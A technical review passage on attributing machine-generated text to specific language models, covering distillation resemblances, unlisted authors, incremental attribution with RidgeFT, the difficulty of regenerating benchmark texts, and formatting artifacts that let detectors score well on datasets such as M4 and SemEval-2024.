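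The "fits none" column is also inconclusive. Falcon3, which has no reported distillation from the three families, has a high figure, so the low figures for Kimi and DeepSeek suggest that they share something with at least one family. But the six models with known teachers scored between 0.6% and 30.2%, all higher than Kimi and DeepSeek, so a low figure isn't a reliable sign of distillation. Falcon3 also dates from 2024, and newer models could resemble GPT or Claude because their developers use similar training methods or because the web text they learn from now includes a lot of GPT and Claude output.

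Public allegations only partly match the resemblances. According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax carried out distillation attacks on Claude. That fits the result for Kimi-K2.6, but ATLAS assigned only 9.3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to Claude. Resemblance can also change between releases, as it did for MiniMax, so a finding about one version shouldn't be applied to the whole family.

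An attributor may also answer "Claude" because it doesn't recognise the real author. To check, Desai and colleagues looked at the reasons that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave. When these three attributed an open model's text to Claude, they usually cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that Claude was a fallback guess. The exceptions were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in whose texts all three attributors noted the same dry wit that they found in Claude's. They noted it far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models, and a separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. This is better evidence of a real resemblance, but it doesn't establish the cause.

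Even in a controlled experiment, it is hard to identify a student model's teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the small model GPT-2 on the outputs of five possible teachers. Comparing the wording of student and teacher barely beat guessing, and the true teacher didn't reliably assign the highest probability to its student's text. Short sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective–noun–verb–adverb, worked better, with accuracies of roughly 50% to 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that teachers trained on the same data may leave the same traces in their students.

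A benchmark's labels are therefore easier to defend if they identify each model by the developer that released it. Separate fields can list the model's base model and any reported teacher model, along with the evidence for each.

### Authors missing from the list

Suppose a method correctly attributes 84% of the texts written by its candidates, about what ATLAS achieved on newer versions in MAABench. If it must always pick a candidate, and a quarter of the texts it receives come from other models, it gets that quarter wrong. Its overall accuracy is then at most 0.75 × 0.84, or 63%, but it would still score 84% on a test that included only texts by its candidates.

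One remedy is to add an "unknown" class and train it on texts from various other models. But the method then learns how those particular models write, and the next new model may write differently. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), a paper on images, makes a similar criticism of earlier methods with an unknown class or a rejection option. These methods avoid overconfident mistakes, but they mainly aim to classify known generators correctly rather than to cope better with difficult new ones.

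A method can reject texts when its confidence is low without an extra class. In the example above, suppose the method rejects 80% of the texts by unlisted models and 10% of the texts it would have attributed correctly. If rejecting a text by an unlisted model counts as correct, the score rises from 63% to 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8, or about 77%. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that attribution among human authors has worked with several thousand candidates when the method could leave texts unattributed.

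Rejection is least reliable for unlisted models that are closely related to listed ones, at least with images. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a test of 27 image generators in which 10 at a time were held out as unknown. The threshold was set to accept 95% of images from the known generators. Fine-tuned versions of known models were the hardest to reject, and Midjourney 6 images were mostly not rejected when Midjourney 7 was on the list. Accepting those images is a mistake if the label is "Midjourney 7" but correct if it is "Midjourney".

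A third option is to test separately whether each candidate model wrote the text. If every candidate is ruled out, the text is attributed to none of them. This also suits a company that only wants to know whether its own model wrote a text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) presents such a statistical test. Its errors were concentrated on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and how hard they were to tell apart seemed to depend on which one was being tested as the author. The test still relies on a list, because the alternative it considers is that one of several named models wrote the text, and it gives no guarantee about models outside that list.

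Removing the candidate set doesn't solve the problem either. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, the attributors could name any model, but they mostly named familiar labs. Fable 5.2 identified the lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and for 35.1% of texts from the other eight labs.

### Does confusing attribution with verification explain the conflicting results?

New detectors for telling human from machine text regularly do very well on the latest benchmarks, yet OpenAI shut down its own detector after six months because it wasn't accurate enough. Bevendorff and colleagues explain this gap by the problem of unlisted authors. They argue that researchers build detectors for attribution and then expect them to perform verification.

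On this view, a detector does well only when the writers in the test resemble those in its training data. Larger datasets don't help in the long run, because human and machine text both become more varied and better models write more like people. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the differences a detector can learn must shrink as the dataset grows.

To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the news dataset of the 2024 PAN competition, each on human texts and texts from one model family. On new texts from the same dataset, the classifiers missed at most 7% of the texts from their own family and wrongly flagged at most 5% of human texts. On a mixture of other datasets, all but the one trained on OpenAI's o1 wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of human texts. No classifier trained on another family could recognise o1's texts, even in the original news dataset.

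The o1 result is the most informative because only the generator changed, while the kind of writing and the prompting method stayed the same. But o1 is a new machine author, and the argument is mainly that *human* writing can't be sampled properly. Training the classifier on o1's texts also fixed that particular failure. The false positives on other datasets are more relevant to the argument, but those datasets also differ in genre and quality, so unfamiliar writers may not be the main cause.

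Bevendorff and colleagues also didn't train a verification method on the same texts to see whether it did better. They suggest that the ready-made detector Binoculars, which missed o1 completely, could be seen as a successful verifier of text by Falcon, the model it uses for scoring. But a Falcon verifier would also have to reject text by Llama 2 and Mistral, and the weaknesses they report for Binoculars are mainly on OpenAI's models. Missing o1 is weak evidence for the argument if it can count as either a failure or a success.

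Poor data may also explain why some detectors score badly. For example, some machine texts in the RAID benchmark are a single character long, and about half of the BLOOMz text in M4 consisted of leftover prompts. A detector can score badly on such texts however its builders framed the task.

The prediction that detection must get harder as datasets grow has not held up well so far. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained detector, on documents from 24 datasets. It caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts by humans. These results call for some caution because one of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer and the detector may have trained on some of these public datasets. Even so, such a low error rate is hard to reconcile with steadily shrinking differences between human and machine text. Bevendorff and colleagues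 had already noted that models might settle into a recognisable "mean style" instead of becoming more human.

Confusing the two tasks therefore explains some of the conflict, especially high benchmark scores followed by failure on a new model, but not all of it. The warning is easier to defend for source attribution, because unlisted authors are certain to cause errors there.

### Adding authors one at a time

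A list of authors can also grow. Class-incremental tests add new authors in stages, and the method has to learn each one without most of the old training texts. People who maintain an attribution tool face a similar problem if they can't collect everything again for each release.

*On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test for machine-generated text. Its dataset, MGT-Academic, has about 749,000 academic and encyclopedic texts by humans and five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral, Moonshot and Llama 3.1. The models polished human texts instead of writing new ones, so every text labeled "machine" also has a human author.

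Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on five of the six authors, then added the sixth while keeping fewer than 100 old texts. Updating a neural network on new texts tends to overwrite what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. With ordinary updating, a classifier based on RoBERTa had an average F1 of 0.60 on all six authors. Techniques for reducing forgetting raised this to 0.66, still far below the 0.84 the classifier reached when trained on all six at once.

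RidgeFT, which Sun and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids updating the network at all. It works as follows:

1. Sun and colleagues train a text encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, on the initial authors. They then freeze it.
2. A fixed calculation reduces the differences between texts by the same author, which often reflect subject or length. A fixed random transformation then expands the result into 4,096 features, written *z*.
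3. For each author *c*, RidgeFT stores the number of texts N_c, the sum of their features q_c = Σz, and the sum of the products of their features A_c = Σzzᵀ. It no longer needs the texts themselves.
4. It computes a classifier by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The solution is W = (A + λI)⁻¹B. Here A is the weighted sum of all the A_c, the columns of B are the weighted q_c, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty. The weights keep authors with many texts from dominating.

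To add a new author, RidgeFT computes that author's three statistics and solves the equation again. This takes a few seconds, compared with about 50 minutes to retrain the whole network. The formula uses the training texts only through the stored sums, so with the same frozen encoder, the result is the same as if it had used all the authors' texts at once. Old authors can still become harder to identify, but only because there are more authors to confuse them with.

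The weak point is the encoder, which is not trained on text from the new authors. In one test with GPT-4o-mini as the new author, ridge regression on the encoder's raw output had an F1 of 0.844 for that author, and the full method reached 0.881. The frozen encoder evidently captured much of what was needed to recognise GPT-4o-mini. Sun and colleagues expect it to capture less as models change, and suggest retraining it periodically.

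RidgeFT was tested on MGT-Academic and AIGTBench, which each have six authors, counting human text as one and five models as the others. Protocols P3, P4 and P5 start with three, four and five of these authors and add the rest one at a time. On P5, averaged over both datasets and the choice of last author, RidgeFT had an F1 of 0.886 overall, 0.902 on the old authors and 0.804 on the new one. Its overall F1 was 0.037 higher than that of the strongest competing method, and its F1 on the new author was 0.107 higher than the best competing score.

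The new author's score is worth examining separately because it makes up only a sixth of the overall average. A method with an F1 of 0.93 on each of the five old authors and zero on the new one would still average 0.775.

The scores also fall as the number of authors grows. In a longer test, Sun and colleagues combined the two datasets, trained the encoder on text from humans, Llama 1, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and then added four more models in order of release.

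| Author added | Authors in total | Overall F1 | F1 on the new author |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | 0.956 | – |
| Mixtral | 5 | 0.940 | 0.936 |
| Moonshot | 6 | 0.884 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0.833 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.795 | 0.702 |

The two lowest scores in the last column are for newer versions of families already on the list. These models were also added last, when there were more authors to choose from, so the table can't show how much being related matters. The errors on AIGTBench suggest that it does matter. The most common confusions were between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini (14.8% of texts in one direction and 10.0% in the other), followed by those between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. None of these would count as errors if the labels were model families.

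Results from the two papers aren't directly comparable, even on the same data. BiC, one of the techniques for reducing forgetting, had an average F1 of 0.70 on the science and engineering texts in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Sun and colleagues got 0.88 with the same technique and type of network on the same part of the dataset. Differences in training probably explain the gap, which is several times larger than RidgeFT's overall lead over its competitors.

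All the generators in the two main datasets date from 2023 and 2024. The newest, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024, almost two years before the RidgeFT paper appeared. The results show that the method can add models from that period as authors with little computation, but not how it would handle models from 2026.

The protocols also treat each new model as a new author, so they leave out updates that add a new release's texts to an existing author, as a benchmark with family labels would usually do. RidgeFT could handle such updates if it kept separate statistics for each author, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

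## Why a test set cannot be generated again exactly

People who extend an attribution benchmark often need new text from its old generators, for example to give a method more training examples or to add essays to a benchmark made of news. La Cava and Tagarelli could include tests with higher temperatures and rewritten articles in OpenTuringBench because they had all seven of its generators on their own server. Nobody can add such tests for a generator that has disappeared or changed.

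### The same texts or the same distribution

Generating a test set again can mean producing the same texts, word for word, or producing new texts from the same distribution. Two samples come from the same distribution if the same model wrote both under the same conditions, so that any given text was equally likely to appear in either. The samples may have no sentences in common, but their average length and most common phrases differ only by chance.

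A researcher needs to run two methods on the same texts to see which ones they disagree on, and publishing the texts is the easiest way to allow this. A published collection is also enough to score any later method under the old conditions. Comparing an old score with one on newly generated text requires only that both sets of texts come from the same distribution, because a method's expected accuracy is then the same on both. Adding a new model as a possible author usually requires even less. The new model must get the same prompts and matching settings, but the old models don't have to run again.

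### Models that disappear or change

A developer that serves a model only through an API can withdraw it at any time. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared 110,000 short texts by five OpenAI models. OpenAI had retired four of the five in January 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared, so nobody outside the company could generate those models' texts again. One of the four, text-davinci-003, had been public for only about 14 months when it was retired.

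The official replacement for a retired model may behave quite differently. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had OpenAI models classify 1,000 online comments as toxic or non-toxic. With the simplest prompt, text-davinci-003 was right 86.2% of the time, while its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was right 68.8% of the time.

Open-weight models stay available longer because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep running them. All seven generators in OpenTuringBench are open-weight, but 15 of the 29 versions in EvoBench and three of the five families in MAABench run only on their developers' servers. A developer may keep a retired model's weights and could then restore access, but until that happens other researchers can't run the model.

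A model can also change while its name stays the same. During 2023, the name gpt-3.5-turbo referred first to a version from March and then to one from June. Ma and colleagues found that, with the simplest prompt, the March version classified 76.7% of the comments correctly and the June version 67.1%. With a prompt that included two worked examples, accuracy instead rose from 73.3% to 77.4%.

These results concern classification, so they don't show whether the model's writing also changed. A silent update doesn't necessarily affect a benchmark score. When Wang and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT, a detector trained on answers from March 2023 still caught nearly all of the answers from September.

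Dated model names make it easier to query the same version again. Of the 15 commercial models in EvoBench, 14 have names such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which identify one version for as long as the developer offers it. The exception is chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to whatever version of GPT-4o the ChatGPT website was using. A researcher who sends the same prompts to that name later may reach a different model.

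Open weights protect against unannounced changes only if the researcher controls the copy. For MAABench, Ko and colleagues ran the Llama and Mistral models themselves but generated text from DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi models through DeepInfra, a hosting company. A host can change its software or store a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, and its customers can't inspect what it runs.

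### Detecting a silent change from the text

Dima and colleagues propose a way to notice a change without access to the model:

1. Send the model a fixed set of prompts and store its answers.
2. Send the same prompts again later.
3. Measure a simple feature of every text, such as its number of words.
4. Compare the old and new distributions of that feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

The test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

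D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For word counts, F₁(x) is the share of old texts with at most x words, and F₂(x) is the same share for the new texts. If 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones have at most 150 words, D is at least 0.15. The test then gives the probability of getting a D at least as large as the one observed if both samples had the same distribution. Dima and colleagues conclude that the model has changed if this probability is below 5%.

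They tried the test on fictional reviews, news stories and tweets that the five OpenAI models wrote at temperature 1. When they split each model's texts into two halves of 11,000, the test raised no false alarms. That comparison used perplexity, which measures how badly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. Two simpler features, word count and the share of words with more than six letters, also reliably separated the models with 8,800 texts per sample. The frequency of common verbs did not, even with 22,000.

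A developer might switch models while someone is collecting the second sample, which would then contain texts from both models. To find the smallest detectable difference, Dima and colleagues mixed texts by text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They compared collections in which the newer model's share differed by a few percentage points. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the test detected the difference.

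| Difference in the newer model's share | Word count, 11,000 texts | Word count, 22,000 texts | All features, 11,000 texts | All features, 22,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 points | 97 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 points | 0 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word count did best here, but nobody can know which feature the next update will affect. Testing all the features avoids having to choose. Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so each feature needs a stricter threshold, which makes the combined test slightly less sensitive.

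A complete switch takes far less text to detect. With n texts in each sample, the gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). The perplexity gap between text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was 0.365, which would pass that threshold with about 30 texts from each. A gap of 0.05, which a minor update might produce, would need about 1,500 from each. Because samples vary, dependable monitoring should use several times these minimums.

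Maintainers of a benchmark could use the same test before adding text from an old generator. They would resend some of the original prompts to the generator and compare its answers with the stored texts. If the test found a difference, they would know not to mix the new texts with the stored ones, but not whether the model, its instructions or its settings had changed. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the texts can be mixed, because an attribution method may rely on features the test doesn't measure. Dima and colleagues also tested only models they knew to be different, and a real unannounced update may be harder to detect.

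### Hidden instructions and reasoning settings

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. Researchers who run an open-weight model can see and save everything it receives. Those who use a website or an API can save their own instructions, but the company running the model may add others that they never see.

Even an odd, seemingly harmless instruction can change the distribution of the generated text. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 fictional book reviews. For two of the sets, they added a sentence to the system prompt. One sentence called the model the "brightest and happiest LLM ever", the other called it the darkest and saddest, and both told the model to ignore them.

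The changes were hard to notice in individual reviews, but the test easily separated both altered sets from the original. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the reviews averaged 0.58 without an added sentence, 0.48 with the happy one and 0.42 with the sad one. The happy sentence made the reviews less positive, so even someone who knew its wording could hardly have corrected for it afterwards.

Many recent models also write separate reasoning text before they answer. Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does, but the available levels differ between models. For MAABench, Ko and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise chose the lowest level. A later researcher can repeat that choice only while the interface still offers it. MAABench includes no tests at higher levels, so its results don't show how much the choice affects attribution.

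### Sampling, and variation at temperature zero

Even with the same model, prompt and settings, sampling almost never produces the same long text twice. Suppose a model gives each of the 200 words in a text a probability of 0.7. The probability of the whole text is then 0.7²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³¹.

Temperature T controls this randomness by raising every word's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the likelier word's probability rises to 0.64 at temperature 0.7. At the temperature of 0.01 used in OpenTuringBench, the model practically always picks the likelier word.

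Even at a temperature of 0.01, the choice between two almost equally likely words is still random. If one word is 1% more likely than the other before the temperature is applied, the model picks it about 73% of the time. Every later word depends on the words before it, so one different choice can change the rest of the text.

Temperature is only part of the procedure, because other settings limit which words the model may pick. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes the common ones. Greedy search always takes the most likely word. Top-k sampling chooses among the k most likely words, while top-p sampling chooses from a pool whose size depends on how the probability is spread. OpenTuringBench used k = 50 and p = 1, so top-p excluded nothing.

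Ma and colleagues point to evidence that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where always taking the most likely word should remove the randomness. One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

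Adding the same numbers in a different order can produce tiny rounding differences, which can decide which of two almost equally likely words a language model ranks higher. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of requests that a server is processing together. An API user can't control it, because the number of requests depends partly on other customers.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can fix all of these things, record the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) and often get the same texts back. This works best on the same type of machine with the same software. An API user can usually hope only to get new texts from the same distribution.

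### Retries and filters

Benchmark builders discard failed generations, so the texts in a benchmark aren't a plain sample of what its generators wrote. The final collection depends on what the builders count as a failure and what they do after one. Suppose a model produces an unusable text half the time on a certain kind of prompt. If it gets one attempt at each prompt, half of those prompts drop out of the dataset, but with up to three attempts, only one in eight does. A test set built with retries therefore contains more of the prompts that the model often fails on.

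To build *RAID*, a large detection benchmark, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) removed failed texts and then balanced the collection so that every human document had one counterpart from each model and setting. MAABench similarly keeps a prompt only if every generator produces an acceptable text within three attempts. For patents and forum questions, 1,494 of 1,500 prompts met this rule with five models, but only 1,441 did with fifteen.

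Suppose a benchmark keeps a prompt only if every model succeeds on it. If a new model is added and fails on some prompts, the old models' texts for those prompts must be removed too, even though the old models have not changed. Maintainers would then have to relax the rule or score every method again on the smaller set.

Other researchers can reapply a published filter whether or not the generators are open, but they can't recover discarded texts that nobody saved, or work out how often each model failed unless the builders recorded it.

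### Resampling barely moves scores, but settings can

Losing the exact texts may not change detectors' scores much. Yu and colleagues generated some of EvoBench's texts a second time and ran all 14 detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT, on both sets of texts from three OpenAI models. In 35 of the 42 pairs of AUROC scores, the difference was below 0.01. The largest difference was about 0.02, for the detector NPR on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

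Repeating the same procedure can therefore produce different texts but nearly the same score. The evidence covers only detection and three models from one company. The scores also appear to be averages over five kinds of writing, and a score on only one kind could vary more. An equivalent check for attribution would be easy to run by having OpenTuringBench's open models answer the test headlines again at the original temperature.

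Changing the generation settings can have a much larger effect. RAID's texts come from 11 models, and Dugan and colleagues tested 12 ready-made detectors on them. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, although one detector couldn't reach that rate. Open models generated each text in four ways, using greedy decoding or random sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared.

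Adding the penalty cut accuracy on machine text by up to 38 percentage points. Detectors did substantially better on greedy text than on sampled text. In the most extreme example, Binoculars detected 100% of GPT-4's greedy news articles but 0.1% of the articles Mistral generated with sampling and a penalty. The articles came from two different models, so the settings can't account for the whole difference.

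The 38 points are a maximum, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. RAID still shows what can go wrong when a dataset's documentation omits the repetition penalty. It also shows why open and closed models are hard to compare on equal terms. The closed models' interfaces offered only slightly different penalties, so Dugan and colleagues generated texts from those models in two ways instead of the four they used for open models.

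OpenTuringBench measures how changed conditions affect attribution. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three methods that Ko and colleagues trained on the benchmark's original news articles. Without the human class, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Task | What changes | ATLAS | DA-MTL | OTBDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing; new headlines from the same source | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
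| E1 | Temperature rises from 0.01 to 0.7 and 1.0 | 89.7 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| E2 | Versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters replace the small ones | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| E3 | Each model rewrites its own earlier articles | 98.8 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| E4 | Models revise or continue human text | 41.9 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| E5 | Models write essays instead of news | 95.7 | 62.2 | 47.9 |

La Cava and Tagarelli also included a task, E6, with texts by humans and by Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, a model that isn't among the candidates. They expected methods to attribute Yi's texts to Llama, because Yi uses Llama's architecture. A simple word-ranking method got the best F1 on E6, 0.755, though it scored only 0.190 on E0. They suggest that it mistook fewer machine texts for human ones. E6 is therefore a weak test of a method's ability to tell models apart.

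E1 most closely resembles a mistake someone could make when generating a test set again, because a researcher who doesn't know the original temperature has to guess it. The size of the error matters, since in La Cava and Tagarelli's results F1 dropped sharply only at temperature 1.0, and the best score at 0.7 was still 0.983. Ko and colleagues' figure for E1 weights the two temperatures equally, so ATLAS must have scored at least 79% at 1.0.

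The methods were trained only on text generated at a temperature of 0.01, so some might regain performance if they were also trained on text from the higher temperatures. But a regenerated test set would have the same mismatch if its settings differed from those used for the existing training data.

E4 has the lowest scores, but it is less relevant here because nobody would accidentally ask a model to revise a human article when the original procedure asked for a new one. It also changes what the label means, because the texts credited to a machine also have a human author, as in MGT-Academic.

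Changed conditions affect some methods more than others. On E3, ATLAS lost 1 point while OTBDetector lost nearly 12. DA-MTL led on E0 but fell behind OTBDetector on E1. A test set regenerated with slightly different settings could therefore change which method scores highest.

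## Formatting and length differences that successive datasets inherit

When researchers refresh a benchmark, they usually generate new machine text but keep the human text, because human writing from before ChatGPT is limited and takes work to collect. If the human texts have a formatting quirk, the next release will probably have it too, and a detector can score well just by spotting it. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found this problem in three successive detection datasets.

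### Classifying texts without reading the words

The study examined ten sets of English scientific text from six detection resources. Six are arXiv abstracts and peer reviews from M4 and the two competition datasets that followed it, SemEval-2024 Task 8 and COLING-2025 GenAI Task 1. The other four are paper introductions from IDMGSP, computer science and physics abstracts from GPABench2, and computer science abstracts from CHEAT.

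They trained a logistic regression on each set. This simple classifier adds up 27 weighted features, including the lengths of texts, sentences and words, how varied the vocabulary is, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits, capitals, repeated spaces and line breaks. None of the features records which words a text contains.

They then normalized the texts and repeated the test. Normalizing turned every line break and run of spaces into a single space, and replaced curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones. The table also shows how well four formatting features perform alone (the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotes and em dashes), and how well a classifier performs using only words and word pairs.

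| Texts | 27 features, macro-F1 | 27 features after normalizing, macro-F1 | Four formatting features, AUROC | Words only, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| Peer reviews (three sets) | 0.854–0.959 | 0.839–0.954 | 0.708–0.822 | 0.947–0.998 |
| IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
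| GPABench2 (two sets) | 0.935–0.940 | 0.934–0.938 | 0.524–0.547 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

On the three arXiv sets, formatting alone separates human from machine text almost perfectly, and normalizing lowers the 27-feature score by 0.20 to 0.27. On the other seven sets, normalizing lowers the score by less than 0.03.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that these scores match or beat those of the competition winners, who reached an accuracy of 0.975 at SemEval-2024 and a macro-F1 of 0.831 at COLING-2025. The comparison favors the simple classifier because it was trained and tested on one kind of text at a time, while the winners' scores cover each competition's whole test.

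### From M4 to COLING-2025

For M4, Wang and colleagues took 3,000 human abstracts from a copy of arXiv's records on Kaggle and had each model write abstracts from the same titles. The human abstracts kept their source's line wrapping, with a median line length of 76 characters. The models' abstracts were mostly unwrapped, with a median line length of about 480 characters. The table shows the percentage of abstracts in each release that contain at least one double space or line break.

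| Release | Double space, human | Double space, machine | Line break, human | Line break, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 100 | 2.2 | 100 | 53.1 |
| SemEval-2024 | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 66.3 |
| COLING-2025 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 90.6 | 26.3 |

On the SemEval-2024 abstracts, a rule that labels a text human-written if it contains a double space, and machine-written if it doesn't, correctly classifies all 15,498 human texts and 98% of the 11,999 machine texts, or about 99% overall.

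The 2025 release removed the double-space difference but not the difference in line breaks. Classifying abstracts by whether they contain any line break would still be right about 82% of the time on equal numbers of human and machine abstracts. The four formatting features do better, probably because they measure how frequent the breaks are and a wrapped abstract has many.

The flaw also spread through texts that weren't copied from earlier datasets. M4 has 3,000 different human abstracts, each stored five times, while SemEval-2024 has 15,498 with almost no duplicates, so at most a fifth of them can be M4's originals. The rest have the same double spaces and line breaks and probably came from the same source, from which M4 also released 2.2 million abstracts. Replacing the human texts doesn't remove the flaw if the new ones are collected from the same source in the same way.

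Wang and colleagues warned that formatting such as "multiple newlines and bullet points" could give machine text away, but in the arXiv set the most telling formatting was in the human text. They also checked their detectors with LIME, a tool that explains a classifier's decisions, and concluded that the detectors used word choice. LIME usually deletes words and measures how the prediction changes, so it can easily miss the effect of the spaces and line breaks between them.

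RoBERTa and a much simpler classifier, which used counts of characters, punctuation and sentences, both scored 100% at telling ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts from human ones. This was a hint that the two sets of abstracts differed in formatting or length.

Wang and colleagues also found that detectors trained on arXiv did badly on other kinds of writing, which they attributed to the distinctive style of academic papers. Line wrapping may be part of the reason. Their RoBERTa detector trained on human and GPT-3.5 abstracts labeled most human texts as machine-written, from about 86% on WikiHow to 97% on peer reviews, as it would if it had learned to use wrapped lines as a sign of human writing. But the same kind of detector trained on ChatGPT's abstracts correctly classified 95.9% of Reddit answers and 91.5% of Wikipedia articles, which is hard to explain if it relied only on line breaks.

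### Do detectors use the formatting?

The 27-feature classifier shows that a giveaway exists in the data, not that any particular detector relies on it. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of machine-written texts and left the words alone. They call the result a format counterfactual:

1. They measure how the human texts in a set are laid out, including line lengths and the rates of double spaces, curly quotes and long dashes.
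2. They strip the formatting from a machine-written text and lay it out again to match those measurements.
3. A program checks that the letters and digits are still the same, in the same order.
4. They run the detector again and see whether its answer changes.

A detector might change its answer after any edit at all, so they added a placebo, in which they lay the same text out to match the *machine* texts in the set. The net Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) subtracts the placebo's effect:

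ARS_net = (F_H − F_M) / N

N is the number of machine texts that the detector labels correctly in their original form. F_H is the number of those texts that it labels as human after the human layout is applied, and F_M is the same count for the machine layout.

The score leaves out machine texts that the detector had already missed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer the average shift in detector score, which covers all the machine texts. It is the average score with the machine layout minus the average with the human layout.

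Take five invented machine texts and a detector that calls a text machine-written if its score is at least 0.5:

| Text | Original score | Human layout | Machine layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The detector is right about A, B, C and D, so N is 4. The human layout makes it call B, C and D human, but the machine layout makes it call only C human. ARS_net is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.50. The average score is 0.55 with the machine layout and 0.33 with the human layout. A detector can therefore have half its correct decisions reversed while its average score shifts by only 0.22.

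Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran the test on three public detectors, none of them trained on these benchmarks. The detectors are a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT answers from the HC3 dataset, OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 output, and RADAR. Each cell below gives the net share of correct decisions reversed, then the average shift in score.

| Texts | HC3 detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
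| M4 arXiv | 57.9%, 0.267 | 23.0%, 0.121 | 5.4%, −0.019 |
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 45.3%, 0.200 | 34.3%, 0.137 | 17.7%, −0.006 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 42.3%, 0.207 | 34.7%, 0.138 | 11.5%, 0.013 |
| IDMGSP | −33.9%, −0.171 | −0.5%, −0.005 | 3.5%, 0.046 |
| CHEAT | −1.6%, −0.010 | 0.4%, 0.000 | 0.0%, 0.001 |

According to the paper's opening summary, re-wrapping reverses 20–27% of a detector's correct decisions. In the detailed results, however, 20–27% is the HC3 detector's average shift in score on the arXiv sets, and re-wrapping reverses 42–58% of decisions.

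The larger figure, 57.9%, represents about 106 texts, because the HC3 detector caught only 183 of the 500 machine abstracts from M4. RADAR caught between 113 and 167 abstracts per arXiv set. The human layout reversed some of those decisions but left RADAR's average score almost unchanged, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that RADAR doesn't rely on formatting.

IDMGSP provides the best evidence that the test measures what it should. Its formatting difference runs in the opposite direction, with line breaks in 24% of machine introductions and none of the human ones. The HC3 detector's result changed sign accordingly. Applying the machine layout, which adds line breaks, reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, while applying the human layout reversed 7.9%. On CHEAT, where the two classes have almost the same formatting, changing the layout had little effect.

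The effect is also one-sided. Wrapped lines make these detectors more likely to label a text as human-written, but giving human texts the unwrapped lines of the machine texts reversed at most 2% of any detector's correct decisions.

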